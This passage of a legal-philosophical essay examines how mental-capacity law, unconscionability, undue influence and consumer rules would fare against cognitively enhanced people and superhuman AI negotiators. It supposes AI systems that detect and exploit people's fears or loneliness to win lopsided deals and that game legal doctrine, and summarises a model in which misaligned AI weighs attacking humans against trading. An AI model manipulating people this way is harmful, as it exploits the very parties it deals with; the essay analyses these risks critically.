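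Appealing to human equality does not easily defeat the argument. As Bostrom and Savulescu explain, Wikler distinguished the false claim that people have equal abilities from the possibly true claim that all competent people should have the same civic status. The principle of equal status covers only competent people, so average adults would lose its protection if they stopped being competent.

Hanson proposed the case as a test for paternalists. Anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives should say whether they would let greatly enhanced people rule theirs. A supporter of present guardianship laws might answer that courts restrict people only because they cannot cope, not because others have superior minds. Wikler's argument would still apply, since average people might be unable to cope in a society built by enhanced people. Someone who accepts guardianship today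 but rejects it in that imagined future therefore has to find a difference between the two cases. Failing the test shows that a person's views conflict, but not which view is wrong. Wikler asked whether people have good reason to distrust self-appointed guardians, or only dislike the idea because this time they would be the ones ruled.

One difference may be the cost of accommodating less able people. Rebuilding a city so that everyone could manage in it unaided would be enormously expensive, which helps explain why people accept step 1. A superhuman mind could write the café owner a plain lease in seconds. The more able the people or systems that set the terms, the harder it is for them to argue that accommodation costs too much. They could still argue that a plain lease gives up something valuable, such as a rent that adjusts every day to conditions on the street. The owner would then lose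 authority for the sake of gains that go largely to somebody else.

Motive may matter too. City dwellers did not build cities to make anyone incompetent. A landlord whose system writes baffling leases because confused tenants pay more has a much weaker claim than they do to arrange things as he likes, and an even weaker one to become the tenants' guardian. The liberal argument in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* rules out enhanced people restricting normal people for their own good, but not making society harder for them to live in. To rule that out too, its defenders need an account of what people who set the terms of social life owe to everyone else.

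### Choosing who can take part

Wikler had worked on such an account with the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Norman Daniels in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice. They argued that every society has a dominant scheme of cooperation, which sets what people must be able to do to take a full part in its economy, government, schools and other large institutions. Whether someone counts as disabled depends on how well their abilities fit the scheme. People design the scheme and can change it, so in choosing one they also choose who will be disabled.

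The book compares this with picking a card game for a group that includes small children. Bridge leaves the children out, while a game simple enough for them bores the adults. The choice of game determines who can play, even though nobody's abilities have changed.

Its authors thought that justice gives people a claim to be included, so a society may not simply adopt whatever scheme produces the most. They also thought that people who would gain from a more demanding scheme have a legitimate interest in it. A society could sometimes satisfy both groups by using medicine or genetic intervention to improve the abilities of those left out. Otherwise it would have to balance the two groups' claims.

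They did not say how to strike that balance. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, complained that they set the problem up well but left it unsolved, without saying how much weight each of the conflicting considerations should get. He denied that the problem was new or intractable. He proposed the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the larger it is and the worse off its recipient is.

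The priority view gives a definite answer once the numbers are known, and that answer depends heavily on how many enhanced people there are. Suppose a more complicated economy would make each enhanced person better off by one unit of well-being and each ordinary person worse off by ten, and that a unit counts five times as much for an ordinary person, who has less to begin with. Each ordinary person's loss then counts as 50, so the change is justified once there are more than 50 enhanced people for every ordinary one. Giving priority to the worse off raises the number of enhanced people needed to justify excluding ordinary people, but it doesn't rule out excluding them.

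Arneson judges arrangements by how well people's lives go, so on his view enhanced people could also make up for excluding the others by sharing the proceeds. The café owner might have a higher income and better health than she has now, even if she could not sign anything important. Anyone who thinks she would still have a complaint must value her authority over her own life apart from its effect on her well-being.

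In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) described the exclusion itself as a possible harm. Unlike the other ways he listed in which enhancing some people might hurt others, this one changes what others may permissibly do to them. Most people think that normal adults may set up a democracy too complicated for some cognitively disabled adults to follow, and may bar children from voting in it. By the same reasoning, beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might have a right to replace that democracy with arrangements in which ordinary humans could not take an effective part. Ordinary humans would become liable to a harm that nobody could permissibly have done to them before, and on this account they would be worse off even if the superior beings never excluded them.

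Douglas presented this as a view people might hold. It was one of five possible harms he considered in an article on whether such harms obviously rule out allowing enhancement. He concluded that they do not, partly because enhancement could also benefit unenhanced people, for instance through lower prices and faster scientific progress. Any doubts about present practice also apply to his comparison, so readers who think it wrong to exclude disabled adults from politics have no reason to let superior beings exclude everyone else.

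Being excluded from politics is also different from lacking legal capacity. If enhanced people ran the government by methods that no ordinary human could follow, the café owner would lose much of her influence over the laws, but she could still have capacity to rent premises under them. She would lose capacity only if she were found unable to make the decision under a legal test. Existing law allows this to happen in two ways.

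### Impairment and the normal mind

One way the threshold could rise is through the meaning of "impairment" in the diagnostic requirement. That requirement now protects the café owner because her mind works as well as most people's. It would stop protecting her if most people were enhanced and "impairment" came to mean having a mind that works less well than theirs.

Doctors can identify the damage from some conditions, such as a stroke, without comparing the patient to other people. Low general ability often involves no such damage. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* suggests that a person may be cognitively impaired just by having inherited many ordinary genes that each lower ability a little, without any distinctive disease process. General ability varies continuously across the population, and nothing in biology marks the point at which low ability becomes abnormal. If that point is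 set by comparison with the rest of the population, it can move when the population changes.

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan has examined a similar idea in his work on people whose mental capacities from birth are no higher than a chimpanzee's. Most people consider such a person badly off, yet nobody thinks a healthy dog is badly off for having a dog's mind. *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* sets out the explanation that most people seem to favour, which McMahan calls the Species Norm Account. It holds that how well off an individual is depends on how its well-being compares with the levels open to those with the mental capacities normal for its species. A dog can be doing very well for a dog, while a human with the same capacities falls far short of what is possible for humans.

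McMahan first ruled out a cruder version, which compares an individual with the average well-being of its species at the time. In some periods nearly everyone's life was short and wretched, yet this version implies that most of those people were doing well. A norm based on capacities avoids this problem, but McMahan later argued in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that it has a similar one, because human capacities also change. Our earliest ancestors may have had minds closer to those of present-day apes than to ours. He saw no good reason to take people alive now as the standard for the whole species, or to leave out future people.

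If the norm changes as the species develops, our ancestors' lives become worse in retrospect whenever their descendants become more able, though nothing about those lives has changed. Genetic enhancement could speed this up considerably. McMahan considered this result implausible and rejected the account. His argument is about how well someone's life is going, not contracts, but a legal standard of impairment that followed the population would have the same odd feature. The café owner, who has an ordinary mind, could become legally impaired overnight because of births or treatments in other people's families, even though the owner's own mind hadn't changed.

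Comparing people only with others like themselves does not help either. McMahan considered measuring each person against the norm for their age, so that infants would not count as badly off. But decline is normal in extreme old age, so by this measure a very old person who had declined as much as others of that age would have suffered no misfortune. In capacity law, the same approach would mean that a 98-year-old whose memory had failed as much as is usual at that age had no impairment.

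McMahan proposed instead to measure people against what is possible for them, given their own natural capacities. Other people's enhancement could then never make the café owner badly off. This is an attractive way to judge how well a life is going, but it would be a poor test for the diagnostic requirement, because someone born unable to understand any contract may be doing as well as her own nature allows. The law needs a standard from outside the individual, but it is difficult to find one that does not rise whenever other people become more able.

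### An example with test scores

Intelligence testing already uses a norm-referenced standard. Publishers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15. To diagnose intellectual disability, clinicians usually look for a score of about 70, two standard deviations below the average, together with difficulties in everyday life that began in childhood. Test performance improved through most of the twentieth century, and publishers kept resetting the average to 100, so an equally good performance earned a lower score on a newer edition.

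Now add a group of enhanced people whose scores average 160 on the old scale, with the same spread of 15. Testers keep the rule that the cut-off lies two standard deviations below the average, but apply it to the combined population. If enhanced people make up a fraction *p* of that population:

- the combined average is 100 + 60*p*;
- the combined standard deviation is the square root of 225 + 3,600*p*(1 − *p*);
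- the cut-off is the combined average minus twice the combined standard deviation.

The 225 is the variance within each group (15 squared), and the other term comes from the 60-point gap between the groups. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

| Enhanced share of population | Combined average | Combined standard deviation | Cut-off on the old scale | Ordinary people below it |
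|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 15 | 70 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 115 | 30 | 55 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 130 | 33.5 | 63 | 0.7% |
| 60% | 136 | 33 | 70 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 145 | 30 | 85 | 16% |
| 90% | 154 | 23.4 | 107 | 68% |
| 99% | 159.4 | 16.1 | 127 | 96% |

The share of ordinary people below the cut-off falls at first, because a minority with very high scores raises the average a little but spreads the scores out a lot. When a quarter of the population is enhanced, the average rises by 15 points, but two standard deviations grow from 30 points to 60. The cut-off therefore drops from 70 to 55, and almost no ordinary person falls below it.

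As the enhanced share grows further, the average keeps rising. Once enhanced people are more than half the population, the spread begins to shrink because most people are alike again. The cut-off returns to 70 when the enhanced share reaches 60%, then climbs quickly. Although ordinary people's abilities have not changed, half of them are below the cut-off when the enhanced share is about 86%, and the proportion approaches 98% as ordinary people become very rare.

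Under this rule, ordinary people would be less likely to count as impaired if a small elite were enhanced, but more likely if a large majority were. The change could also be abrupt. If the enhanced share of a society rose from 75% to 90% within a generation, more than half of its ordinary members would drop below the threshold.

An IQ cut-off does not test capacity, however. Someone with a score of 60 may understand a simple tenancy, and someone with a score of 130 may be too delirious to understand anything. An ordinary tenant who fell below the new cut-off would still pass the functional test for any lease she could understand and weigh. But she would lose the protection that the diagnostic requirement gives her when a lease is beyond her. An assessor could then say that an impairment prevents her from following the lease, even though everybody would have called her mind normal fifty years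 earlier.

The simplest reply is that testers choose the reference class, so they could go on comparing ordinary people with ordinary people. If the superior minds are AI systems, there is hardly any reason to change this, since nobody includes software when working out the human average. There is also no sensible way to count AI systems. If every running copy counted as a member of the population, a company could push the café owner below the cut-off by running more copies.

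Enhanced humans would be harder to leave out of the norm, because they would be citizens, neighbours and eventually most of the people clinicians see. A separate norm for unenhanced people would protect them from being newly labelled impaired, but it would also make them a separate legal class, as children are now. A legislature could avoid both results by fixing "impairment" at the level of ability that counted as impaired on a chosen date. That would turn the norm-referenced standard into a fixed threshold, and the legislature would have to justify the date.

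### Deals too complicated for anyone

The other route needs no diagnosis at all. Some disability campaigners want to remove the diagnostic requirement, on the grounds that it singles out people with mental disabilities. The law would then have a purely functional test, and anyone who failed it would lack capacity, whatever the reason. Applied to a world full of superhuman counterparties, such a test gives rise to an argument from complexity:

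1. A person lacks capacity for a decision if she cannot understand and weigh the relevant information, even with all practicable help.
2. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option.
3. Superhuman minds will design deals whose foreseeable consequences no unaided human can understand and weigh.
4. No unaided human will therefore have capacity for those deals.

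As such deals make up more of economic life, the café owner could take part in less of it on her own authority. She fails because the task is too hard for her, which is the reason the threshold view gives, and nobody has to compare her with the landlord's system.

Some writers think this is already happening on a small scale. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* claims that advanced societies seem to require increasing cognitive capacity, while their ageing populations may have less of it. But the rise in demands is hard to measure, because technology removes difficulties as well as adding them. A person who could never have crossed a strange city with a paper map may now do it easily with a phone. Many people with learning disabilities also live well in cities with suitable support, which suggests that Wikler's contrast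 with the farm depends partly on how little help the city offers.

Step 1 of the argument already allows for help, and a system able to design a lease with thousands of interacting clauses could probably also explain which five would matter most to a café. The law requires only that a person can grasp the main points once someone has explained them, as in *Gibbons v Wright*, and a patient can consent to heart surgery without being able to read the scan. Step 3 is therefore true only of deals whose main points cannot be explained accurately in simple terms, and there may be few of those.

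This reply is good but incomplete, because somebody has to decide which points are the main ones. In heart surgery, patients and surgeons mostly agree on what matters, such as the chance of dying and the length of the recovery. In a deal designed by a superhuman mind, the most important effect might come from how dozens of minor clauses interact, and a short explanation that left it out would give the café owner a false sense of understanding. An explanation that included it might be too long for her to weigh. She also can't check whether anything was left out, so the explanation's value depends on who provides it.

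The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in step 2 raises a similar problem. Consequences that no human could have predicted would not count as reasonably foreseeable today, so the café owner does not need to understand them. But if most businesses used systems that could predict them, a court might begin to say that anyone acting reasonably would have foreseen them. The required understanding would then rise with the technology, even though the statute's wording had not changed. A court could prevent this by asking what a human could foresee without such a system, but it would then have to disregard cheap, widely available predictions, including some the owner would have wanted to know about.

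She could also make the simpler decision of whether to follow a trusted adviser. People already do this when they let a fund manager choose their investments. They need to understand what they are handing over, how the adviser gets paid, what could go badly wrong and how to take the authority back. An ordinary adult can grasp these things even if the investments are far beyond her. The argument from complexity concerns unaided humans and gives no reason to think that people would lack capacity to choose their help.

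Even if the argument succeeded, its practical effect would depend on which body of law applied. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a finding of incapacity allows someone else to make the decision in the person's best interests, so a purely functional version of the Act could let others take over the most complicated parts of everyone's life. In contract law, a lease that no human could understand would usually be voidable, so a landlord whose system produced such leases would be bound by them while his tenants could walk away. The English rule protects a counterparty who did not know of the incapacity, but it would not help him much, because he could hardly claim ignorance of something true of every tenant. He would therefore have a strong reason to offer a lease that people could follow.

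A test that every human fails would also no longer serve its purpose in court, which is to identify the people who need protection that others do not. Judges who wanted to keep it useful would probably read "understand" as "understand as well as a reasonable human being can". The café owner would then have capacity to sign a lease that no tenant could properly follow. If she needed protection from it, a court would have to base that protection on the terms of the lease or on how the landlord obtained her signature.

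## The view that the law should judge the bargain, not the person

For centuries judges have set bargains aside because of their terms, or because of how one party got the other to agree, without finding anything wrong with either party's mind. Supporters of this view would leave the capacity tests as they are and use the same grounds against firms with superhuman negotiators.

One attraction is the narrow remedy. If a court cancels the café owner's lease on these grounds, it leaves the rest of her affairs alone, and she avoids an official finding of incapacity that others could use against her later. The doctrines also compare the two parties, which no capacity test does.

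American law already intervenes in bargains more than it once did. According to *Precontractual Justice*, an article on fairness in bargaining, the traditional rules only stopped one party from actively interfering with the other's free will. Fraud law now includes duties to disclose information, and the rules on mistake, duress and unconscionability have expanded similarly.

### Unconscionability

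Giovanni and Cesira Amadio, aged 76 and 71, had moved to Australia from Italy and could read little English. In 1977 a bank manager came to their house with a mortgage, which they signed to guarantee the debts of their son's building company. They thought they were risking at most $50,000 for six months, but the document set no limit. The bank knew that the company was in serious trouble and did not tell them. When the company failed, the bank demanded almost $240,000. The High Court of Australia set the mortgage aside in *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), although the couple had mental capacity. Under that decision, a weaker party has to show that:

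1. she was at a special disadvantage in dealing with the other party, so that there was no reasonable equality between them;
2. the stronger party knew this, or knew facts that made it evident;
3. it was therefore unfair for the stronger party to obtain or accept her agreement.

The stronger party must then prove that the bargain was fair, just and reasonable, or lose the benefit of it. Justice Mason explained that he called the disadvantage "special" because a difference in bargaining power alone is not enough. The disadvantage must seriously affect a person's ability to judge her best interests.

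The same court later showed how much a claimant has to prove. Harry Kakavas, who had a gambling disorder, lost $20.5 million at baccarat in a Melbourne casino in 2005 and 2006. The casino had courted him with cash and flights on a private jet, and he argued that it had exploited his addiction. The court rejected his claim in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013). It found that he could look after his own interests, since he sometimes chose to stay away from the tables. It also held that the stronger party must actually know of the disadvantage or deliberately avoid finding out about it. The judges spoke of a "predatory state of mind", for which indifference to the other side's interests is not enough.

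This requirement is hard to apply when a firm negotiates through software. The landlord may have told his system to get good leases and never read the café owner's messages, while the system detected that she was exhausted and frightened of losing the premises. A court would have to decide whether the landlord knew what his software had detected. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a fault on a trading platform let a program sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and upheld the trades. That program followed fixed rules, but when a system finds for itself which fears to exploit, no programmer has chosen the tactic. The same approach would therefore excuse nearly every firm that used such a system.

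Canada has removed the difficulty by not requiring knowledge at all. David Heller delivered food in Toronto for $400 to $600 a week under a contract that he had accepted on his phone. It sent any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands, and he would have had to pay about US$14,500 to begin. In *Uber Technologies v Heller* (2020) the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the arbitration clause. The majority held that unconscionability has two elements:

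- an inequality of bargaining power, which exists when one party cannot adequately protect its own interests in making the contract;
- an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one.

The majority gave "cognitive asymmetry", where only one party can in practice understand what the terms will mean, as an example of unequal bargaining power. This is close to the café owner's position, except that the landlord may not understand the lease either, and only his system does. A court would presumably treat the system's understanding as his, since he benefits from the terms.

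Justice Brown agreed that Heller should win, but for a different reason, and objected that the majority's test would make contracts far less certain. That objection is stronger in a world of superhuman negotiators than it was in 2020, because when one side is always much better at reading contracts, every case depends on whether the bargain was improvident.

### Undue influence and vulnerable adults

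A person can understand a bargain perfectly well and still agree to it because somebody else has come to dominate her will. The House of Lords set out the English rules on undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a group of appeals mostly about wives who had mortgaged their homes to support their husbands' businesses. There are two ways to prove it:

- **Actual undue influence.** The claimant shows that the other party used improper pressure, such as threats, and that this led her to agree.
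- **Presumed undue influence.** She shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party about her affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then show that she acted freely.

The law presumes trust in some relationships, such as those between solicitor and client or doctor and patient, but not between landlord and tenant. People who use an AI system daily for advice may come to trust it as they would a solicitor, and the firm that runs the system may also want to buy their property.

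Something similar happened with a human adviser in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974). Bundy, an elderly English farmer, mortgaged his farmhouse to the bank to support his son's failing company. He had relied on the bank's managers for years, and the one who brought the papers did not suggest that he get advice elsewhere. The Court of Appeal set the mortgage aside. Lord Denning wanted to base the decision on a general principle of inequality of bargaining power, which he thought lay behind undue influence, duress and several other doctrines. The House of Lords disapproved of this in 1985, partly because Parliament had already passed laws to protect weaker parties where it thought necessary. English judges therefore still require something more specific than unequal bargaining power to set a contract aside.

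English courts can also protect capable adults before they sign anything. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a man in his fifties lived with his parents, who were 90 and 85. The local authority alleged that he assaulted and threatened them, controlled who could visit, and pressed his father to transfer the house to him. Since the parents had capacity, nobody could use the Mental Capacity Act to make decisions for them. The Court of Appeal held that the High Court could still act under its inherent jurisdiction, an old judge-made power to protect people who cannot protect themselves. This power covers a vulnerable adult who has mental capacity but who is, or whom the court reasonably believes to be:

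- under constraint;
- subject to coercion or undue influence; or
- for some other reason unable to make a free choice or give real consent.

In *DL* the court's orders restrained the son and left the parents free to make their own decisions. Lord Justice McFarlane described the aim as restoring the autonomy that someone else's behaviour had taken away. A judge could use the same power to stop a company's system from messaging a lonely man every night to press him to sell his house.

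Protection under this jurisdiction can also come close to taking over a person's decisions. In *Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019), a High Court judge stopped a blind man of 97, who had capacity, from living with his son in dangerous conditions as he wished. The judge thought the relationship had deprived the man of a free choice. If courts began to find that superhuman persuasion deprives people of free choice, they could use the third category to overrule any adult who had talked to such a system. The jurisdiction is safer for the people it protects when its orders restrain only the party applying the pressure.

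### Consumer law and universal vulnerability

European consumer law used to treat vulnerability as an exception. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the test for most sales methods is their effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The directive gives extra protection to groups vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity.

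Natali Helberger, Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and colleagues argued in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that this division no longer works because digital markets make every consumer vulnerable. An online firm can record how someone behaves, learn when that person is easiest to influence, and redesign its shop to match, while the customer sees only the result. A well-educated adult may resist an offer at noon and accept it at 2 a.m. after an argument. *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* therefore proposes placing more of the burden of proof on traders that use such methods, so that consumers would not have to prove manipulation they cannot see.

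On this account, vulnerability depends on the relationship between a person and a firm. Being vulnerable implies nothing about a person's intelligence and gives nobody a reason to take decisions away from her. But a court cannot use the claim that everyone is vulnerable to decide which sales to cancel, because most online purchases are harmless. The account therefore also includes a list of suspect practices.

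The European Court of Justice moved partly toward this view in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024). The Italian competition authority had fined a lender for presenting personal loans together with unrelated insurance, so that customers might think they had to buy both. An Italian court asked whether the average consumer was still a rational economic actor or whether judges should take account of the limits that psychologists have found in human reasoning. The European judges kept the standard of the well-informed, circumspect consumer, but added that cognitive biases may still impair such a person's decisions. They also held that offering the two products together is not unfair in all circumstances, but that where it is, the authority may require the lender to give customers time to reflect between signing the two contracts.

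An ordinary, sensible adult can therefore be open to manipulation without being deficient, and the court could protect her by changing the seller's conduct. The court did not adopt the broader view that all consumers are always vulnerable.

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025 nobody may sell or use an AI system there that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
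- it materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it thereby leads someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A companion rule bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The café owner would struggle to use either rule if the landlord's system only used good arguments and good timing, because under the Act's recitals, ordinary lawful persuasion such as advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The firm could face large fines for a breach, but the contract would not automatically be cancelled. Consumer law would help her even less, because she took the lease for her business, not as a consumer.

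The European Commission plans to fill some gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. In its October 2024 review of existing consumer law, the Commission estimated that unfair practices online cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. From July to October 2025 it held a public consultation on subjects including deceptive design, addictive features and personalised offers that exploit people's weaknesses. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it became law.

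### The rule for minors

Unconscionability and undue influence require proof about a particular bargain. A minor, however, can generally cancel a contract just by proving their age, even if the price was fair and the other party did nothing wrong.

The rule can be very hard on the other party. In *Halbman v. Lemke* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1980), a minor agreed to buy a used car for $1,250 and had paid most of the price when the engine failed. He left the car with a garage and did not pay for the repair, and it ended up a wreck. The court let him cancel the contract and recover what he had paid, without compensating the seller for the damage. Other American states and England are less generous to the minor in such cases, but the adult always takes some risk.

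If minors could cancel every contract, few shops would sell to them on credit. Contracts for necessaries, such as food, clothing and lodging, are therefore an exception, and a minor must pay a reasonable price for them. What counts as necessary depends on the buyer's circumstances. In 1908 an English tailor sued a Cambridge undergraduate for the price of eleven fancy waistcoats and other items, and lost because the young man already had enough clothes.

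A legislature could give every human the same right to cancel a contract with a superhuman counterparty, without proof of exploitation. But a minor's power to cancel ends a reasonable time after the minor comes of age. An adult who could cancel because AI systems were cleverer than she was would reach no comparable milestone, so the legislature would have to invent a deadline. The rule would also treat a rich, experienced investor with a team of lawyers the same as a confused pensioner.

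### The sale of a farm

An example shows how these rules differ in practice. Suppose a healthy woman of 58 sells a farm worth 1,000,000 to a company for 400,000, after two hours of negotiation with its AI system. She has never had the farm valued. The system tells no lies, but it has noticed from her answers that she dreads another winter alone there, and it offers to complete the sale within a week. The rules would probably lead to the following outcomes.

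| Rule | Without advice | After independent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity test | Sale stands | Sale stands |
| Minors' rule, extended to adults | She may cancel | She may still cancel |
| Unconscionability | Uncertain; strongest in Canada | Usually fails |
| Undue influence | Fails, unless she had come to rely on the system | Usually fails |

She passes the capacity test because she knows what she is selling, for how much, and that she will have to leave. A court might treat the low price as a reason to look for signs of illness, but here it would find none. Advice from a lawyer or valuer might help someone on the borderline of capacity, but it makes no legal difference to someone who already had capacity.

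The extended minors' rule lets her return the 400,000 and take back the farm. She could do the same even if she had sold it for its full value and land prices had then risen. Her right doesn't depend on how well she understood the sale, so independent advice doesn't affect it.

Whether an unconscionability claim succeeds depends on the country and the facts. In Australia, the system's superior skill probably does not put her at a special disadvantage, because she could have telephoned a valuer. Her case is stronger if the company knew she was recently bereaved and could hardly think about money. In the classic English case, *Fry v Lane* (1888), the court set aside purchases from two poor and ignorant sellers who had received far too little and had no independent advice. She was also underpaid and unadvised, but the owner of a valuable farm is not poor in the usual sense, and an English judge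 would look for some other serious weakness. In Canada, she could argue that only the system understood what the farm was worth to both sides and that the price was plainly improvident. The company would reply that she could have protected herself by phoning a valuer.

If she made that call, the valuer would tell her that she was giving away 600,000. If she still sold, that would look like her own choice, perhaps made to be free of the place by Christmas. But the majority in *Uber Technologies v Heller* pointed out that advice helps only as far as it reduces the inequality. It does more for people who don't understand a bargain than for people who are desperate. A signed form doesn't prove that the advice helped, either. In *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022), the High Court of Australia found it unconscionable for a lender to enforce loans to a man with no regular income, even though he had produced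 certificates from a lawyer and an accountant.

A claim of undue influence fails on the basic facts because two hours of bargaining with a buyer's negotiator do not create a relationship of trust. It would be stronger if the company had supplied her farm-management software for ten years and she had followed its advice on seed, loans and taxes. She could then show trust and confidence, and a sale at 40% of value would call for an explanation, so the company would have to prove that she acted freely. Independent advice would be good evidence that she did, but under *Etridge* a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under another's influence.

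A human valuer is enough help when the only problem is the price. If the company had offered her a thirty-year contract full of interacting clauses, she might have needed an AI adviser as capable as its negotiator. Firms are already preparing for customers with such help, and Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, expects them to answer consumers' AI agents with agents of their own. He cites the insurer Allstate, where AI now writes nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages that claims staff send each day, and people only review them. Two equally good systems might remove the disadvantage that unconscionability is meant to correct. But if the richer side can afford a better one, the owner would still be outmatched despite having received independent advice.

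### What a right to cancel costs

The farm owner does best under the minors' rule, but that does not by itself settle which rule humans should want, because buyers know the rule and can change what they offer. Suppose a buyer would pay 100 for something if the sale were certain to stand. It expects a one-in-five chance that the seller will cancel, which would cost it 30 in delay, fees and wasted preparation. The expected cost is 30 × 0.2, or 6, so the buyer will pay at most 94.

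Everyone who sells to this buyer then gets a lower offer, including the four in five who would never cancel. Anyone who won't accept less than 96 loses the sale. The café owner might find that no landlord will fit out premises for a tenant who can cancel, unless a company or an AI system guarantees her lease.

For some people that price would be worth paying. On a farm worth 1,000,000, the same discount is 60,000. An owner who faced more than a one-in-ten chance of losing 600,000 to a superhuman negotiator would gain on average from having the right to cancel, assuming that cancelling got her everything back. The harder such negotiators are to resist, the more the right is worth. But the one-in-five chance would increase, because sellers would cancel whenever land prices rose, and buyers would lower their offers further in response.

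A short deadline keeps these costs down. EU consumers can withdraw from most contracts made at a distance within 14 days without giving a reason, which leaves little time to speculate on prices. This right does not extend to sales of land, and it would do little for someone who discovers the effect of a lease only in its fourth year.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give another reason to keep contracts enforceable. They consider future AI systems with goals that humans do not share, and argue that the law should protect humans by letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue. In their model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent earns 5,000 and leaves the victim with nothing, a mutual attack earns each side 1,000, and leaving each other alone earns each side 3,000. Both sides would prefer peace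 to a mutual attack, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

Trade can give both sides a reason not to attack, provided that courts enforce it. In a single sale, each side gets 1 if they do not trade and 3 if both perform. Without enforcement, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, while the seller gets 0. Both sides foresee this, so they do not trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so performing is the better choice. An attack still earns far more than any one sale, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 sales at 3 each, each side has earned more than it would have from an attack.

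Giving humans a right to cancel any contract with an AI system would undermine this arrangement. The system would again risk delivering without being paid, and might do better to attack. On Salib and Goldstein's argument, a general right to cancel could therefore do much more harm than a 6% discount.

They do discuss voidable contracts, but with the AI as the weaker party. Children may cancel contracts because contract rights can harm those who use them badly, and present AI systems sometimes make foolish bargains too. One customer reportedly talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They conclude that AI systems should get contract rights once the systems can reliably benefit from them. They also observe that strict penalties burden unusually competent actors less, because those actors can comply more easily, and they apply this to AI systems that break rules against gaining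 too much power. The same reasoning would support a demanding duty of fair dealing for a superhuman negotiator, which could presumably tell when it was exploiting someone.

In their model, both sides gain equally from each sale. Suppose instead that a superhuman negotiator took most of the benefit, so that the AI gained 4.5 from each sale and the human gained 1.5. Trade would then become better than an attack after 1,112 sales for the AI, but only after 3,334 for the human. A sale like the farm owner's, which leaves the human worse off than no sale, would give humans no reason to keep trading. Some review of exploitative bargains might therefore help preserve the peace that enforceable contracts are supposed to secure.

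### AI systems as parties and litigants

If AI systems could make contracts for themselves, courts would have to decide whether they have capacity too. Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, thinks a sufficiently general system could have it. English and American courts decide whether someone agreed to a contract by looking at words and conduct, not private thoughts. He compares this with Alan Turing's test, in which a machine succeeds if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a human's. On this view, the system must behave like a party that can promise, bargain and perform, but it does not need a conscious mind.

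He also reads the Restatement's capacity rule as a test of outward behaviour. That reading fits the volitional limb better than the cognitive limb, because only the volitional limb depends on what the counterparty had reason to know. The rule requires understanding, and judges use behaviour as evidence of it.

An outward test would easily admit a superhuman system to the market but do nothing to protect the people who deal with it there. Linarelli asks, without answering, whether engineers should build a "disability" into such systems so that they could not out-negotiate people. This would remove the source of the inequality, but it could also remove benefits for both sides, because a system that can find the café owner's weak points can also find a lease that suits her and the landlord better than anything they would have thought of. Restricting what the system may do with its knowledge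 of her would be more useful than making it less capable.

His own conditions support this. He argues that humans could reasonably refuse to contract with an AI system unless it could take part in exchange as humans understand it, with some grasp of reciprocity, trust, cheating and the other side's interests. Nancy Kim, reviewing the article for Jotwell, remarks that the law may already have admitted parties with alien values by recognising companies. She also wonders whether modern contract law reflects the human values he wants AI systems to share, given how little it requires of people who click "I agree".

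A capable AI system would also be able to use the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls such systems "consumers of law" and describes agents that buy data, negotiate licences and go to court when a supplier breaks a promise. He expects that they could make legal doctrine malleable. Unconscionability looks particularly vulnerable. A system that has read every reported case could keep its terms just within what judges tolerate, recommend an independent adviser at the right moment, and compile a record that makes the bargain look careful and fair. The café owner's right to a review would then depend on whether she had comparable help in court.

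### Targeted review and its limits

Defenders of review can answer the objection about cost, because they propose to cancel exploitative bargains, and honest buyers rarely make those. If cancellation still costs a buyer 30, but paying a fair price lowers the chance of it from one in five to one in a hundred, the expected cost falls from 6 to 0.3 and the buyer can pay 99.7. A buyer can reduce the risk by explaining the terms and paying properly, whereas a minor may cancel however well the other side behaves.

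But targeted review may be too weak against dishonest buyers. A firm that obtains something worth 100 for 40 gains 60 if the sale stands and loses 30 if a court cancels it. On average it profits if courts cancel fewer than two-thirds of such sales, and many victims never sue. To deter exploitation, courts or regulators would have to add penalties or find the bad bargains themselves.

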